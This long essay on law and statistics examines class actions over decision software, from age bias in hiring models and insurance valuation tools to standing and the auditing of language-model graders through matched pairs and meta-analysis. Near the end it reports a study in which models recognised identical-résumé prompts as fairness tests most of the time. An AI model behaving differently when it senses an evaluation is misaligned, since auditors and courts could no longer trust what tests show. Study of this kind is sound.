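### Could one applicant use the same evidence alone?

Justice Kennedy's question is a good one to ask about a model. If an older applicant sues by herself over the grading model, she has to bring figures about the group, because disparate impact is a claim about rates. A class would bring the same figures. The answer to his question is therefore often yes when the issue is whether the model has a disparate impact.

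An applicant can use the figures, though, only if they describe the system that graded her. An applicant to Employer B in the pooling example could not use the combined rates of 42% and 18%, because Employer B would answer that it selected 10% of both groups, and her claim would fail. Similarly, someone graded by one version of a model could not rely on a figure for another version without evidence that the two behave alike. This suggests a practical way to define a class, which is to include only people who could each use the evidence if they sued alone. The result would often be several smaller classes, each with its own figure.

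The evidence would be weaker support for her claim to money. Everyone at the pork plant put on gear, and 18 minutes was a reasonable rough estimate of how long any one of them took. A gap of four percentage points doesn't estimate what each older applicant lost, because most lost nothing and a few lost a good grade entirely. *Tyson* therefore gives much stronger support for using group figures to prove that the model disadvantages older people than for using them to show which older people it harmed.

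Missing records might help the plaintiff. California's rules on automated-decision systems require employers to keep the data for four years, so an employer that had deleted its grades would have created the gap in the evidence itself, much as Tyson did. But the majority based its reasoning on wage law, where *Mt. Clemens* had let workers fill such gaps by inference for seventy years, and no equally settled rule covers discrimination claims about software.

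### Twenty-one loan officers

Even where courts allow a sample, it has to be a good one. In the Supreme Court of California's *Duran v. U.S. Bank National Assn* (2014), 260 current and former loan officers claimed overtime. The bank owed no overtime to officers who spent more than half their working time selling outside the office. The trial judge had his clerk draw twenty names "from the proverbial hat". Nineteen of the people drawn testified, along with the two named plaintiffs. All 21 said they worked mostly in the office, so the judge found that the bank owed overtime to all 260. He awarded about $15 million, or more than $57,000 each.

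The award depended on an estimate that the officers worked 11.86 hours of overtime a week. Drogin, the statistician from *Dukes*, testified for the plaintiffs that the margin of error was 5.14 hours, or 43.3%. The true average could have been anywhere from 6.72 to 17 hours, so the bank might have owed anywhere from a little over half the award to well over the full amount. By the time of the appeal, even the plaintiffs conceded that the estimate was too imprecise. In *Bell v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2004), by comparison, the two sides' experts had worked out a plan together, the parties had deposed 295 people, and the margin of error was under an hour.

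The sample's selection was a bigger problem than its size, because a larger sample chosen the same way would have repeated the mistake. After the draw, the judge gave everyone a second chance to leave the class. Four of the twenty people in the sample left, compared with fewer than one in fifty of the others, and two of the four said that the plaintiffs' lawyers had urged them to leave. The lawyers had also chosen the two named plaintiffs, after four earlier ones testified that they worked mostly outside the office. The judge then refused to hear the bank's evidence about anyone outside the sample, including sworn statements from 75 class members that they spent most of their time out selling. The California justices ordered a new trial.

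Sample size is seldom a problem with a model, because an expert who has the logs can draw ten thousand graded applications as easily as twenty. Selection bias could be a serious problem if the *Mobley* plaintiffs have to ask employers for records one at a time, because the employers that cooperate may be those with the least to hide.

All 21 witnesses in the case gave the same answer, but Drogin calculated that up to 13% of the class might still have been different. The same arithmetic applies to employers that use a vendor's model. If an expert picks 21 of the vendor's customers at random and finds that the model marks older people down at every one, up to 13% of the customers could still be free of the problem. To lower that figure to 1%, the expert would have to sample about 300 customers and find the problem at all of them.

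In *Duran*, the California justices said there must be "some glue that binds class members together apart from statistical evidence", but they didn't decide whether a sample can ever prove liability to a whole class. For applicants, the glue could be documents showing that one version of a model, with the same instructions, graded all of them. The court also thought group statistics fitted discrimination cases better than overtime cases. An employer's treatment of one loan officer doesn't show whether another was selling outside the office, whereas a discriminatory policy can disadvantage even employees who do well under it. The court applied California's own class-action law, so its decision doesn't bind federal judges, but its treatment of sampling would be hard to fault anywhere.

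### Letting a trained model decide the individual questions

Salib proposes a way around the objection to Trial by Formula. He reads the Supreme Court's cases as requiring accuracy about each person, whatever reasons the justices gave. On this view, the plan in *Dukes* failed because it would have given every woman the same answer. Salib would also begin with a random sample of the class and have a jury decide those people's claims. But he would then train a machine-learning model on the evidence and verdicts to predict what the jury would have decided for everyone else. Each class member would get an answer based on her own evidence. Because the individual questions could be resolved so easily, common questions would predominate.

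In a case about a grading model, a court might use the trained model to decide whether each applicant was qualified, or whether a recruiter would have hired her if she had got a B. Salib also offers a weaker version, in which the trained model's outputs are only presumptions that either side may challenge.

The proposal doesn't help plaintiffs who lack a common question. Salib partly anticipates this by criticizing *Dukes*. He argues that the majority confused having a common question with being able to win on it, because if Wal-Mart had no discriminatory policy, all the women's claims would have failed together. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about San Francisco's police officers in *Stockwell*. Salib therefore prefers to read *Dukes* as a ruling about predominance. His criticism is reasonable, but the majority said it was ruling on commonality, and lower courts have to follow that.

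Getting enough verdicts to train a model would also take a lot of court time. The first phase of the *Duran* trial took forty court days for 21 class members. At that pace, a thousand verdicts would take about 1,900 court days. Models already trained on large amounts of text need fewer examples, and a judge could shorten the hearings, but a few dozen verdicts would probably not be enough to show that the model was reliable for unusual applicants.

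Salib answers two objections to trusting the model. The first is that it would be biased, and he replies that the ordinary safeguards of a trial would keep bias out of the verdicts, and so out of a model trained on them. The second is that nobody could see its reasons, and he replies that juries don't explain themselves either. His first answer is weaker, because a model trained on a small sample can pick up a pattern that no juror had in mind. If most of the sampled applicants with a career break happened to have weak claims, the model might reject nearly everyone who had taken one. Separate juries make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same mistake about the same kind of person. A court that adopted the proposal would be compensating people for one model's disposition by using another model that has dispositions of its own.

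The weaker version deals with much of this, because an applicant whom the model had misjudged could ask for a hearing. The more applicants do so, the less time the method saves. Its best use may also be narrower than Salib suggests. An expert who can rerun the grading model doesn't need to predict a jury's verdict to find out whether a graduation year lowered someone's grade. Nobody can rerun a human recruiter's decision, so in those cases a prediction trained on real verdicts might be better than any other method available to the court.

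## Whether a shared tendency harmed each person

Even perfect evidence that a grading model marks older applicants down would not show whether it harmed a particular applicant. Someone who would have got a D with any graduation year was not harmed, and neither was someone who got an A. Plaintiffs often argue as if proving the tendency also settled whether it changed each person's grade.

The closest test comes from car insurance, where insurers' software made the same kind of deduction when it valued huge numbers of wrecked cars. Owners sued as a group, arguing that the deduction was always too big. Appeals courts at first disagreed about whether the owners could sue as a group, but nearly all have now said they can't.

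### One minivan and four values

When a crash destroys a car, the insurer usually owes the owner the car's "actual cash value", roughly what a buyer would have paid just before the crash. The software that estimates this value finds similar cars for sale and reduces their advertised prices to account for haggling. The owners say hardly anyone haggles now that people compare prices online.

An accident in May 2019 destroyed Jessica Clippinger's Dodge minivan. As the Sixth Circuit's *Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co* (2026) recounts, the software found four similar vans in Tennessee, advertised at $15,800 to $18,803. It took between $790 and $940 off each price for haggling, or about 5%. It then adjusted for mileage and features and averaged the results. Clippinger accepted the average, $14,490, but later sued on behalf of the owners of some 90,000 vehicles. She wanted State Farm to refund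 the haggling deduction to everyone. During the lawsuit, three appraisers also valued her van:

| Source of the value | Value of the van | Underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| State Farm's appraiser | $14,432 | None; State Farm paid $58 too much |
| State Farm's software without the haggling deduction | $15,280 to $15,430 | $790 to $940 |
| Clippinger's appraiser | $17,757 | $3,267 |
| Court-appointed appraiser | $18,476 | $3,986 |

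Suppose a jury finds that buyers don't haggle. That finding doesn't show which of the four values is right. If State Farm's appraiser was right, Clippinger got everything she was owed despite a bad deduction. If the court-appointed appraiser was right, State Farm underpaid her by about $4,000, and most of that had nothing to do with haggling. (Her policy made a value binding once two appraisers agreed on it. Hers came round to $18,476, and State Farm paid the difference.)

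The same thing happens across a whole class. Suppose the deduction is wrong and costs every owner $865, while the rest of the estimate is right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,500. State Farm then underpays about 72% of the owners and pays the other 28% enough. Without the deduction, it would underpay 50%. So the deduction lowers every payment, but it makes an adequate payment inadequate for only about 22% of owners.

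In October 2025 a divided panel of the Sixth Circuit upheld Clippinger's class. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the panel agreed that a breach of contract is an injury whether or not the customer lost money. The full court vacated that decision and in April 2026 ruled for State Farm, ten to seven. Judge Murphy wrote for the majority that State Farm had promised to pay a certain value, not to avoid a certain deduction. A jury would therefore have to value each vehicle, and those individual questions would outweigh any common ones. Refunding the deduction to everyone would have avoided these valuations, but it would have stopped State Farm from proving that it had paid a particular owner enough. It would also have shortchanged owners like Clippinger, whose van may have been worth thousands more than the refund would cover.

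Judge Gibbons, in dissent, thought that removing an unjustified deduction must always raise the payment. If some other adjustment in the owner's favor was justified, the insurer should have made it anyway, so it can't excuse the deduction. This argument is a good answer to an insurer that wants credit for adjustments it owed. But it depends on the rest of the estimate being right, and in Clippinger's own case two appraisers valued the van about $2,300 and $3,000 above what the software would have produced without the deduction.

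She also made the more practical point that such a case had already worked. In June 2025, an Arkansas jury heard a class action over the same State Farm deduction, found that State Farm had broken its contract with every class member, and set the damages at the amount of the deduction. State Farm then agreed to a settlement, which a judge preliminarily approved in March 2026. So a jury can manage a trial of this kind, but the majority objected that trying the case this way takes away a defense.

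### A duty to pay the right sum or to use the right method

In the summer of 2025, three other appeals courts, on slightly different facts, reversed the certification of classes of owners suing Progressive companies. In the Third Circuit's *Drummond v. Progressive Specialty Insurance Co* (2025), the company averaged its software's figure with one from a used-car guide. The haggling deduction came to 6.7% on average. On a car worth $15,000, a wrongful deduction of that size takes about $1,000 off the software's figure and $500 off the average. If the guide overvalues the car by $1,000, the owner still gets $15,000. The Third Circuit accepted that a wrongful deduction would always lower the payment, but held that the owners had to show the payment fell below the car's true value.

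The evidence of a shared tendency was strongest in the Seventh Circuit's *Heather Schroeder v. Progressive Paloverde Insurance Company* (2025). J.D. Power calculated the deduction from past sales, but it excluded every sale above the advertised price as an outlier and, until mid-2021, every sale at exactly that price. The remaining data could show only discounts, so the software projected a discount for every car to which it applied the deduction. The deduction lowered the valuation of Heather Schroeder's Toyota by $655. The Seventh Circuit still rejected the class. It reasoned that even if every car sold at its advertised price, the comparison cars might have been better than the wrecked one in ways the software did not account for.

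A shared tendency can leave a particular person no worse off, as in Lynn Freeman's case. Progressive valued her Chevrolet at $20,531.63, but she still owed about $30,000 on it. Separate insurance covered the rest of the loan, and she had to pay a $2,000 deductible whatever the car was worth, so a higher valuation would have saved money for the other insurer, not for her. In *Lynn Freeman v. Progressive Direct Insurance Company* (2025), the Fourth Circuit majority held that she lacked standing because she had not suffered the kind of concrete injury needed to sue in federal court. Judge Berner disagreed, calling hers "a classic pocketbook injury", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Patti (2025) reported in November, in *4th Circ. Won't Review Reversal Of Car Valuation Class Cert*, that the full court had declined to rehear the case.

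The owners' main success in an appeals court was the Ninth Circuit's *Jama v. State Farm* (2024), which involved two deductions, one for haggling and one for the typically worse condition of used cars. Washington State's insurance rules allowed a deduction for condition but, as the court read them, none for haggling. Each owner who lost money to the haggling deduction had therefore lost exactly the amount deducted, and those owners could sue together. Owners challenging the condition deduction could not, because some of their cars really were in worse condition. A year later, in *Ambrosio v. Progressive Preferred Insurance Co*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel refused to allow a class action over a haggling deduction in Arizona, which had no such rule.

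These cases differ in whether the law forbids the step itself or only the wrong result. The Seventh Circuit distinguished a duty to pay the right amount from a duty to calculate it in a particular way. If the duty concerns the method, the breach can be the same for everyone, because the insurer used the same method on everyone. In February 2026 a Massachusetts federal judge certified classes of homeowners whose insurers had deducted depreciation on the cost of labor, according to Greenberg Traurig. The homeowners claimed their policies didn't allow that deduction at all, so whether each payment was reasonable didn't matter.

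State Farm conceded in *Clippinger* that its argument could defeat a class even if an insurer picked values by throwing darts. Some owners would gain from values picked that way. But under this distinction, even an insurer that knowingly took 5% off every car for no reason would face only separate claims for several hundred dollars each, and few people would bring them. Owners might still get an order against the deduction. The Sixth Circuit assumed without deciding that the deduction's accuracy was a common question, partly because ruling otherwise might have prevented a class from seeking such an order.

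Disparate-impact law focuses mostly on the method of selection, which helps applicants who challenge a grading model. Under *Connecticut v. Teal*, an employer can't excuse a biased model by showing that its recruiters made up for the bias later. But Title VII bars back pay for anyone the employer turned down for a reason other than discrimination. Applicants trying to prove that the model is unlawful are therefore in much the same position as the owners in *Jama*, but their position is closer to Clippinger's when they ask for lost wages.

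Job applicants graded by software can show how it affected their results more easily than a car owner whose car was valued by software. The car owner has to argue about the car's market value to show that the software got it wrong. A grade is the software's own output, so an expert can find out what it would have been by rerunning the application with a later graduation year. That still doesn't show whether a better grade would have led to a job.

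### Software that handles insurance claims

The choice between result and method also matters in suits against health insurers. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* and *Barrows v. Humana*, the plaintiffs say that the insurers relied on a tool, nH Predict, to cut off payment for nursing and rehabilitation care. The tool uses records of earlier patients to estimate how long someone will need care. The *Lokken* plaintiffs allege that about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed. Patients with the best claims are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials is probably lower. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

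In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the *Lokken* claims because Medicare law displaced them. He let the plaintiffs pursue breach of contract, on the theory that UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in California, rests on a similar promise. Cigna's PxDx software checks whether a test or procedure matches the patient's diagnosis, and the plaintiffs say company doctors then rejected the mismatches in batches without opening the files. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case continue because, under the plaintiffs' health plans, a medical director was to decide medical necessity.

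If these companies promised that a doctor would judge claims but had a program do it, everyone whose claim the program decided lost the same thing. That makes a better class claim than an allegation that the program was usually wrong, but it doesn't establish that a doctor would have approved anyone's care. In *Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), patients complained that an insurer had judged their mental-health claims by guidelines stricter than their plans. The Ninth Circuit, whose ruling binds the judge in the Cigna case, held that they couldn't get every claim reconsidered merely because the insurer had used faulty guidelines. The class had to consist of people whose claims the faulty parts might have affected.

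In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners in Illinois allege that State Farm's fraud-screening software singles out Black customers' claims for extra checks, causing longer waits and more paperwork. These checks may harm homeowners even if State Farm eventually pays them in full. But a homeowner whose claim the software passed immediately did not have to wait, so a damages class would probably have to be limited to people whose claims it flagged. In September 2023, a federal judge let part of the housing discrimination claim proceed.

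The leading rulings in these four suits came on motions to dismiss, and none decided whether the policyholders could sue as a class. They establish that the claims are plausible, which is much less than the owners in the car cases had to prove.

### How many uninjured people a class can include

A class defined by exposure to a model will nearly always include people the model didn't harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the Supreme Court held that every class member needs standing to recover damages. TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people's credit files as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, but had sent only 1,853 of the files to other businesses. Only those 1,853 people could recover damages for the false label. The Court left open whether a judge can certify a class before removing the members who lack standing.

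The Supreme Court agreed to decide in *Labcorp v. Davis* whether a damages class can include uninjured people. Blind patients had sued over check-in kiosks they couldn't use, on behalf of a class that might be entitled to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Labcorp replied that many class members had preferred the front desk anyway, so weren't harmed. In June 2025 the Court dismissed the case without deciding it. Justice Kavanaugh, the only dissenter, would have ruled that a damages class can't include uninjured people.

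The appeals courts therefore still go their own ways:

- The Second Circuit wrote in *Denney v. Deutsche Bank* (2006) that no class may contain members who lack standing, though it allows a judge to define the class so as to leave them out.
- The First Circuit rejected a class in *In re Asacol* (2018) because about 10% of the members were uninjured and nobody had a manageable way to identify them.
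- The D.C. Circuit thought 12.7% too many in *In re Rail Freight* (2019), again because the plaintiffs had no way to remove them without individual hearings.
- The Ninth Circuit refused to set any limit in *Olean*, the tuna case, and asks instead whether sorting out the uninjured would overwhelm the common questions.

In *Drake v. Bayer*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the Ninth Circuit to change its approach and adopt a rule against certifying any class with many possibly uninjured members. On 21 April 2026 a divided panel upheld the class.

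Gibson Dunn explains that in *Healy v. Milliman* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that absent members of a damages class must produce evidence of standing by summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides whether a trial is needed. Circumstantial evidence can be enough. If Judge Lin certifies a damages class in *Mobley*, its members will have to produce such evidence before trial. For a class that seeks only a court order, the D.C. Circuit recently reaffirmed that one member with standing is enough, according to Greenberg Traurig.

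Judge Bush suggested another obstacle in his separate opinion in *Clippinger*. He would have judges consider standing when they ask whether a class is large enough, and refuse certification when the vast majority of absent members lack standing. That could defeat a case about a grading model under the usual way of counting.

### The lost job and the lost chance

In the example that runs through these chapters, 300,000 older applicants each have a 46% chance of an A or a B instead of 50%. Suppose the four-point drop is the same for every one of them and that an early graduation year never helps anybody. The number of injured people then depends almost entirely on what counts as the injury:

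| Injury | People injured | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| A lower chance of a good grade | 300,000 | 100% |
| A lower chance, followed by a C or a D | 162,000 | 54% |
| A good grade lost because of the graduation year | 12,000 | 4% |
| An interview lost because of that grade | 6,000 | 2% |

(The last row assumes, as before, that recruiters interview 60% of applicants after a B and 10% of the same applicants after a C.)

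If the injury is a lost grade, 96% of the class is uninjured, far more than the First or D.C. Circuit would accept. Individual suits would be no better. Let *p* be the chance of a good grade without the early year and *q* the chance with it. Among the people who got a C or a D, the share who would otherwise have done better is

(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*) = (0.50 − 0.46) / 0.54 ≈ 7.4%.

A plaintiff in a civil case must normally show that the defendant more likely than not caused her loss. Each of the 162,000 would lose her case because the probability that the model caused her low grade is only 7.4%, although it certainly caused about 12,000 of the low grades. People who blame a drug or a chemical for an illness have long faced the same problem. In the second *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* decision (1995), the Ninth Circuit required evidence that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk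 of birth defects, because only then would the drug more likely than not have caused a particular child's defects. The early graduation year raises the risk of a low grade only from 50% to 54%.

Better records can help show who was harmed. If the software always picks the likeliest grade, an expert can change the year on each file, rerun the software and list who lost a grade. If it draws at random, the expert also needs the original draws, which few operators would think to save. Without them, nobody can identify the 12,000 people who lost a grade.

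If the injury is the lost chance, the difficulty mostly disappears, since everyone in the example lost the same four points. The Supreme Court treated an unequal chance as an injury in *Northeastern Florida Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993), where builders challenged a city program that reserved some contracts for businesses owned by women or minorities. The Court held that having to compete on unequal terms injured the builders, and that they did not need to show they would have won a contract. Judge Lin's definition of the injury in *Mobley* follows the same idea.

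But the builders wanted a court order, and damages are harder to get. In *Texas v. Lesage* (1999), a man rejected from a doctoral program complained that the university had considered race. The Court held that he could get no damages if the university would have rejected him anyway, though he might still have sought an order about future admissions. Defendants will also cite *TransUnion* and argue that a lower chance is only a risk that did not harm the 138,000 people who got good grades regardless. That seems right for damages, and those people are easy to exclude because the employer has their grades.

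For the other 162,000, a court could award a fraction of the loss. Judge Posner suggested this for employment cases in *Doll v. Brown* (1996), so that someone who lost a one-in-four chance of a promotion would get a quarter of its value. Here each person would get 7.4% of the value of a good grade. The employer would pay the right total, because 7.4% of 162,000 is about 12,000.

This looks a lot like the plan that the Supreme Court rejected in *Dukes* as "Trial by Formula", and the employer would say so. The best reply is that the *Dukes* plan gave everyone an average of other women's losses, while this one would pay each applicant for a chance she herself lost. That reply works only if every applicant lost the same chance. If the four points are an average of twenty points for some applicants and none for the rest, the employer would be paying people who lost nothing. The Eighth Circuit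 rejected something similar in the Folgers case. The coffee buyers argued that the misleading canisters had raised the price for everyone, but the court would not let those who weren't misled "piggyback" on those who were, as Gibson Dunn reports.

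## How an evaluation can tell a shared tendency from an average of opposite ones

An average gap of four points could mean that a model marks older applicants down by about four points at every employer that uses it, or that it marks them down heavily at some employers and favors them at others. Nobody could find out which was true of Wal-Mart's managers, but an expert with access to a model can find out by rerunning the same applications with one feature changed, in one employer's system after another.

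Researchers have tested human recruiters in a similar way by sending employers invented applications, but they can send only a few for each job. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, estimated that with ten applications per job, such an experiment could identify only 7–10% of the jobs where employers discriminate, while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the others. With a model, cost is the main limit on the number of applications.

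### From a sample of settings to a gap in each

The expert first has to choose which settings to test, where a setting is one combination of employer, task, instructions and model version. Ideally she draws them at random from the vendor's customer records. Testing one typical job posting forty times is no substitute. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of a posting can trigger bias in how models treat candidates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 6,006 real postings and tried four pairs of invented candidates on each. If employers differ greatly in size, the expert can also draw settings in proportion to each employer's number of older applicants. Her results then describe older applicants rather than employers, which suits a class action better.

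Next she builds matched pairs, which takes more care than swapping names. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns, replaced the applicant's college with one of three comparable universities, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Then they asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended identity. Without this check, a finding of no bias might only mean that the model had not recognized the applicant's race or sex.

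In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) varied age by changing the college graduation date so that a candidate appeared either 35 or younger, or 45 or older. They made ten comparisons of two candidates in each of 76 occupations. They ran every version twenty times, swapping the order of the candidates in half the runs.

The rest of the deployed system has to stay as the employer had it, including the model version, the instructions, the cut-off and the degree of randomness. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared 18 models with and without a request to explain their choices, and the request increased measured bias in some and reduced it in others. An expert who adds such a request when the employer did not use one is therefore testing a different system.

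Now she can calculate the gap. For each application *j*, let *aⱼ* be the share of runs in which it gets an A or a B with the later graduation year, and *bⱼ* the share with the earlier one. With *n* applications in setting *i*, the estimated disadvantage is

*dᵢ* = Σ(*aⱼ* − *bⱼ*) / *n*,

and its sampling error, *sᵢ*, is the standard deviation of those *n* differences divided by √*n*.

If an application has about a one-half chance of a good grade, grading 1,250 applications once with each year gives a sampling error of about 2 points. Repeating the runs averages out the model's randomness but not the differences between applications. Suppose the model's response to the early year varies between applications with a standard deviation of 20 points. With twenty runs of each version, the expert would need only about 160 applications for the same sampling error, but the model would have to produce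 6,400 grades instead of 2,500. Repeats are therefore most useful when real applications are scarce or when she wants to know how the model treats one particular person.

### The mean and the between-setting variation

The estimates from different settings will differ partly by chance and partly because the true gaps differ. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine trials from different hospitals, and their usual method works here too. They assume that the true gaps follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The mean is the average disadvantage, and τ is the between-setting variation, or how much the true gap differs across settings.

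Cochran's *Q* compares the spread of the estimates with the spread that sampling error alone would produce:

*Q* = Σ*wᵢ*(*dᵢ* − *d̄*)², where *wᵢ* = 1/*sᵢ*² and *d̄* = Σ*wᵢdᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.

If the true gap is the same in all *k* settings, *Q* averages *k* − 1. Jackson and Turner (2017), in *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, give its average when the true gaps vary:

E[*Q*] = (*k* − 1) + *C*τ², where *C* = Σ*wᵢ* − Σ*wᵢ*²/Σ*wᵢ*.

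Turning this around gives an estimate of the variation:

τ² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *C*, or zero if the result is negative.

The estimate of the mean then gives each setting a weight that allows for both kinds of spread:

μ = Σ*vᵢdᵢ* / Σ*vᵢ*, where *vᵢ* = 1/(*sᵢ*² + τ²), with a standard error of 1/√Σ*vᵢ*.

The share of settings in which older applicants are worse off is Φ(μ/τ), where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a bell curve below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean.

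### Forty settings with the same average

Suppose an expert tests 40 settings, with a sampling error of 2 points in each, and finds a mean disadvantage of 4 points. Each setting's weight is 1/4, so *C* is 10 − 0.25 = 9.75. The table compares the results for a between-setting variation of 1 point and of 8 points.

| | Variation of 1 point | Variation of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean disadvantage | 4 points | 4 points |
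| Standard error of the mean | 0.35 | 1.30 |
| Mean divided by its standard error | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| Expected *Q* | 39 + 9.75 × 1 ≈ 49 | 39 + 9.75 × 64 = 663 |
| Settings that favor older applicants | Almost none | 31% |
| 95% range for the true gap in another setting | 2 to 6 points | −12 to 20 points |

Both averages are statistically significant, so an expert who reported only the average would give a judge the same impression in both cases. If the true gaps were identical, *Q* would exceed about 54.6 only one time in twenty. The expected values of *Q* are 49, which is below that cut-off, and 663, which is far above it. With a variation of 1 point, nearly every setting disadvantages older applicants and the model looks like one policy, but with a variation of 8 points, the model marks older applicants down at some employers and not at others.

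The last row uses a formula from *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that the ordinary confidence interval shows only how precisely we know the mean. In one of its examples, an exercise program for people with heart failure improved a quality-of-life score by about 7 points on average, but the true effect in a comparable study could be anything from a 20-point improvement to a 5-point decline.

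*Q* itself would be a poor legal test because it doesn't measure whether the gaps differ in direction, which is what a court needs to know. Even with a variation of only 1 point, *Q* would exceed the cut-off about 28% of the time. It also grows with the amount of testing. If the expert ran sixteen times as many pairs, the sampling error would fall to half a point and the expected *Q* would rise to 195. A vendor could then say truthfully that the gaps were not uniform, although nearly every setting would still disadvantage older applicants. Experts often report another statistic, *I*², which is the share of the observed variation that is real. It doesn't measure direction either, and the extra testing would raise it from 20% to 80%.

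The share of settings also differs from the percentage of biased decisions, which William Bielby could not give in *Dukes*. When the variation is 1 point, only about 4% of older applicants miss a good grade because of an early graduation year, but the early year works against older applicants in almost every setting. Defendants will quote the 4%, which matters a great deal for damages, but the share of settings bears more directly on commonality.

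### When a bell curve gives the wrong answer

The figure of 31% depends on the assumption that the true gaps follow a bell curve. Very different patterns can have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 8:

| True gaps in the 40 settings | Settings that favor older applicants | Possible class |
|---|---|---|
| Spread along a bell curve | About 12 | Hard to define, unless something on record predicts the direction |
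| 20 points in 8 settings, none in the other 32 | None | People graded in the 8 settings |
| 12 points in 20 settings, −4 points in the other 20 | 20 | People graded in the first 20 settings |

The second pattern resembles what researchers have found among human employers. In the three experiments that Kline and Walters reanalyzed, the standard deviation of the gaps across jobs averaged about twice the mean gap, the same ratio as 8 to 4. In the two newer experiments, most jobs showed little discrimination and a few showed a lot. The oldest was consistent with no discrimination in favor of Black applicants at any job. If the gaps had followed a bell curve with that ratio, nearly a third of the jobs would have shown a gap in favor of the group that did worse overall.

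An expert should therefore also look at the individual settings, but counting how many estimates point each way exaggerates the disagreement. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) sent applications to large American companies, and 21 of the 97 they analyzed appeared to favor Black applicants. Chance could easily explain all 21. In the 40-setting example with a variation of 1 point, a sampling error of 5 points instead of 2 would make about nine settings appear to favor older applicants when practically none did.

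One remedy is to pull each estimate toward the mean until the spread of the estimates matches τ, and then count. *Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses*, part of a study that compares countries, uses this formula:

calibrated gap = μ + (*dᵢ* − μ) × √(τ² / (τ² + *sᵢ*²)).

With a mean of 4, a variation of 1 and a sampling error of 5, an estimate of −3 becomes about 2.6, so the apparent advantage for older applicants was probably noise.

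If some settings really do favor older applicants, the next task is to find out which ones. The handbook of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence (unrelated to Cochran's *Q*), distinguishes effects that reverse direction from effects that vary only in size. It advises researchers to choose in advance a few characteristics that might explain the differences, and mentions a common rule of thumb of at least ten studies per characteristic. By that rule, 40 settings would support about four characteristics, such as occupation or whether the employer retrained the model. An expert who notices a fifth afterwards can check it on twenty new settings, whereas medical researchers would usually have to wait years for new trials.

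### What can go wrong

Names can signal social class as well as race, and Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. This ambiguity may not help a defendant much, because Kline and Walters think courts would probably see the use of racially distinctive names as a pretext for discrimination even if employers took them only as a sign of family background. But it could change who belongs in the plaintiff class, because if a model reacts to names that suggest a poor family, Black applicants with other names may not be affected.

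The best check is to compare many names individually. Kline and colleagues sorted 76 first names into two groups by how often employers contacted applicants with those names. Distinctively White names made up 35 of the 53 names in the group contacted more often and only 3 of the 23 in the other. Contact rates did not differ significantly among names associated with the same race and sex, so employers probably weren't reacting mainly to other features of the names.

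Age is difficult to change on a résumé without changing something else. If an expert changes a graduation year from 2015 to 1985 on a résumé whose first job began in 2016, she creates a gap of about thirty years, and the model may score the applicant lower because of the gap. She could instead use applications that state that they list only recent experience, or add earlier jobs and then test separately how the model responds to a longer career.

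Models may also recognize an artificial test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names. The models ranked them equally every time, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, they volunteered that description only 2% of the time. An expert should therefore submit the two applications in a pair separately, or mix them with ordinary applications. If the deployed system ranks candidates side by side, she should also shuffle the order, because being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference that Vohra and Ravikiran measured.

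The study included two kinds of control that any expert could copy. One was a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different hobby, which shows how much the results move when nothing relevant has changed. The other was a bias that the researchers planted in the data. When they added a disparity of half a rank, their method recovered 0.48 of a rank, but its estimates for the smallest planted disparities were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They also caught a mistake of the kind that matched pairs are meant to prevent. In one part of the study, Black and White names had ended up on different applications, and an apparent gap of 0.32 points shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the names on the same applications.

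Choosing settings for their results is a more serious problem because it can make an unbiased model look biased. If an expert tested a model that ignores age in 200 settings, with a sampling error of 2 points, and reported only the 40 with the largest disadvantages, those 40 would all point the same way and average about 2.8 points. One clue would be that the selected estimates are too similar, with a *Q* of about 8.5 when sampling error alone should produce about 39.

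A defendant's expert can mislead a court in the opposite direction by comparing which settings show a statistically significant gap and which don't. Cochrane warns against this practice. If the true gap is about 4 points in every setting and the sampling error is 2 points, roughly 19 of the 40 settings will show no significant gap.

A test can also change the wrong feature. A model that ignores graduation years might still mark down old software skills, long careers or dated job titles. Matched pairs that differ only in graduation year would then show no gap, even though the model disadvantages older applicants. Gaebler and colleagues found that hiding names and pronouns made little difference to the disparities in their data, and that race and sex could still be predicted from what remained. The expert should therefore test each likely stand-in for age separately, then test them together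 in combinations that occur in real applications. She should also count how many class members have each feature, in case they need separate classes.

Finally, a model can be consistent without discriminating against anyone. Suppose it marks down every résumé with two columns because it reads the text in the wrong order. A matched-pair test of page layout would show a large gap that barely varied between settings, but page layout is not a protected characteristic. The applicants would have something in common but no discrimination claim, unless members of a protected group used that layout more often.

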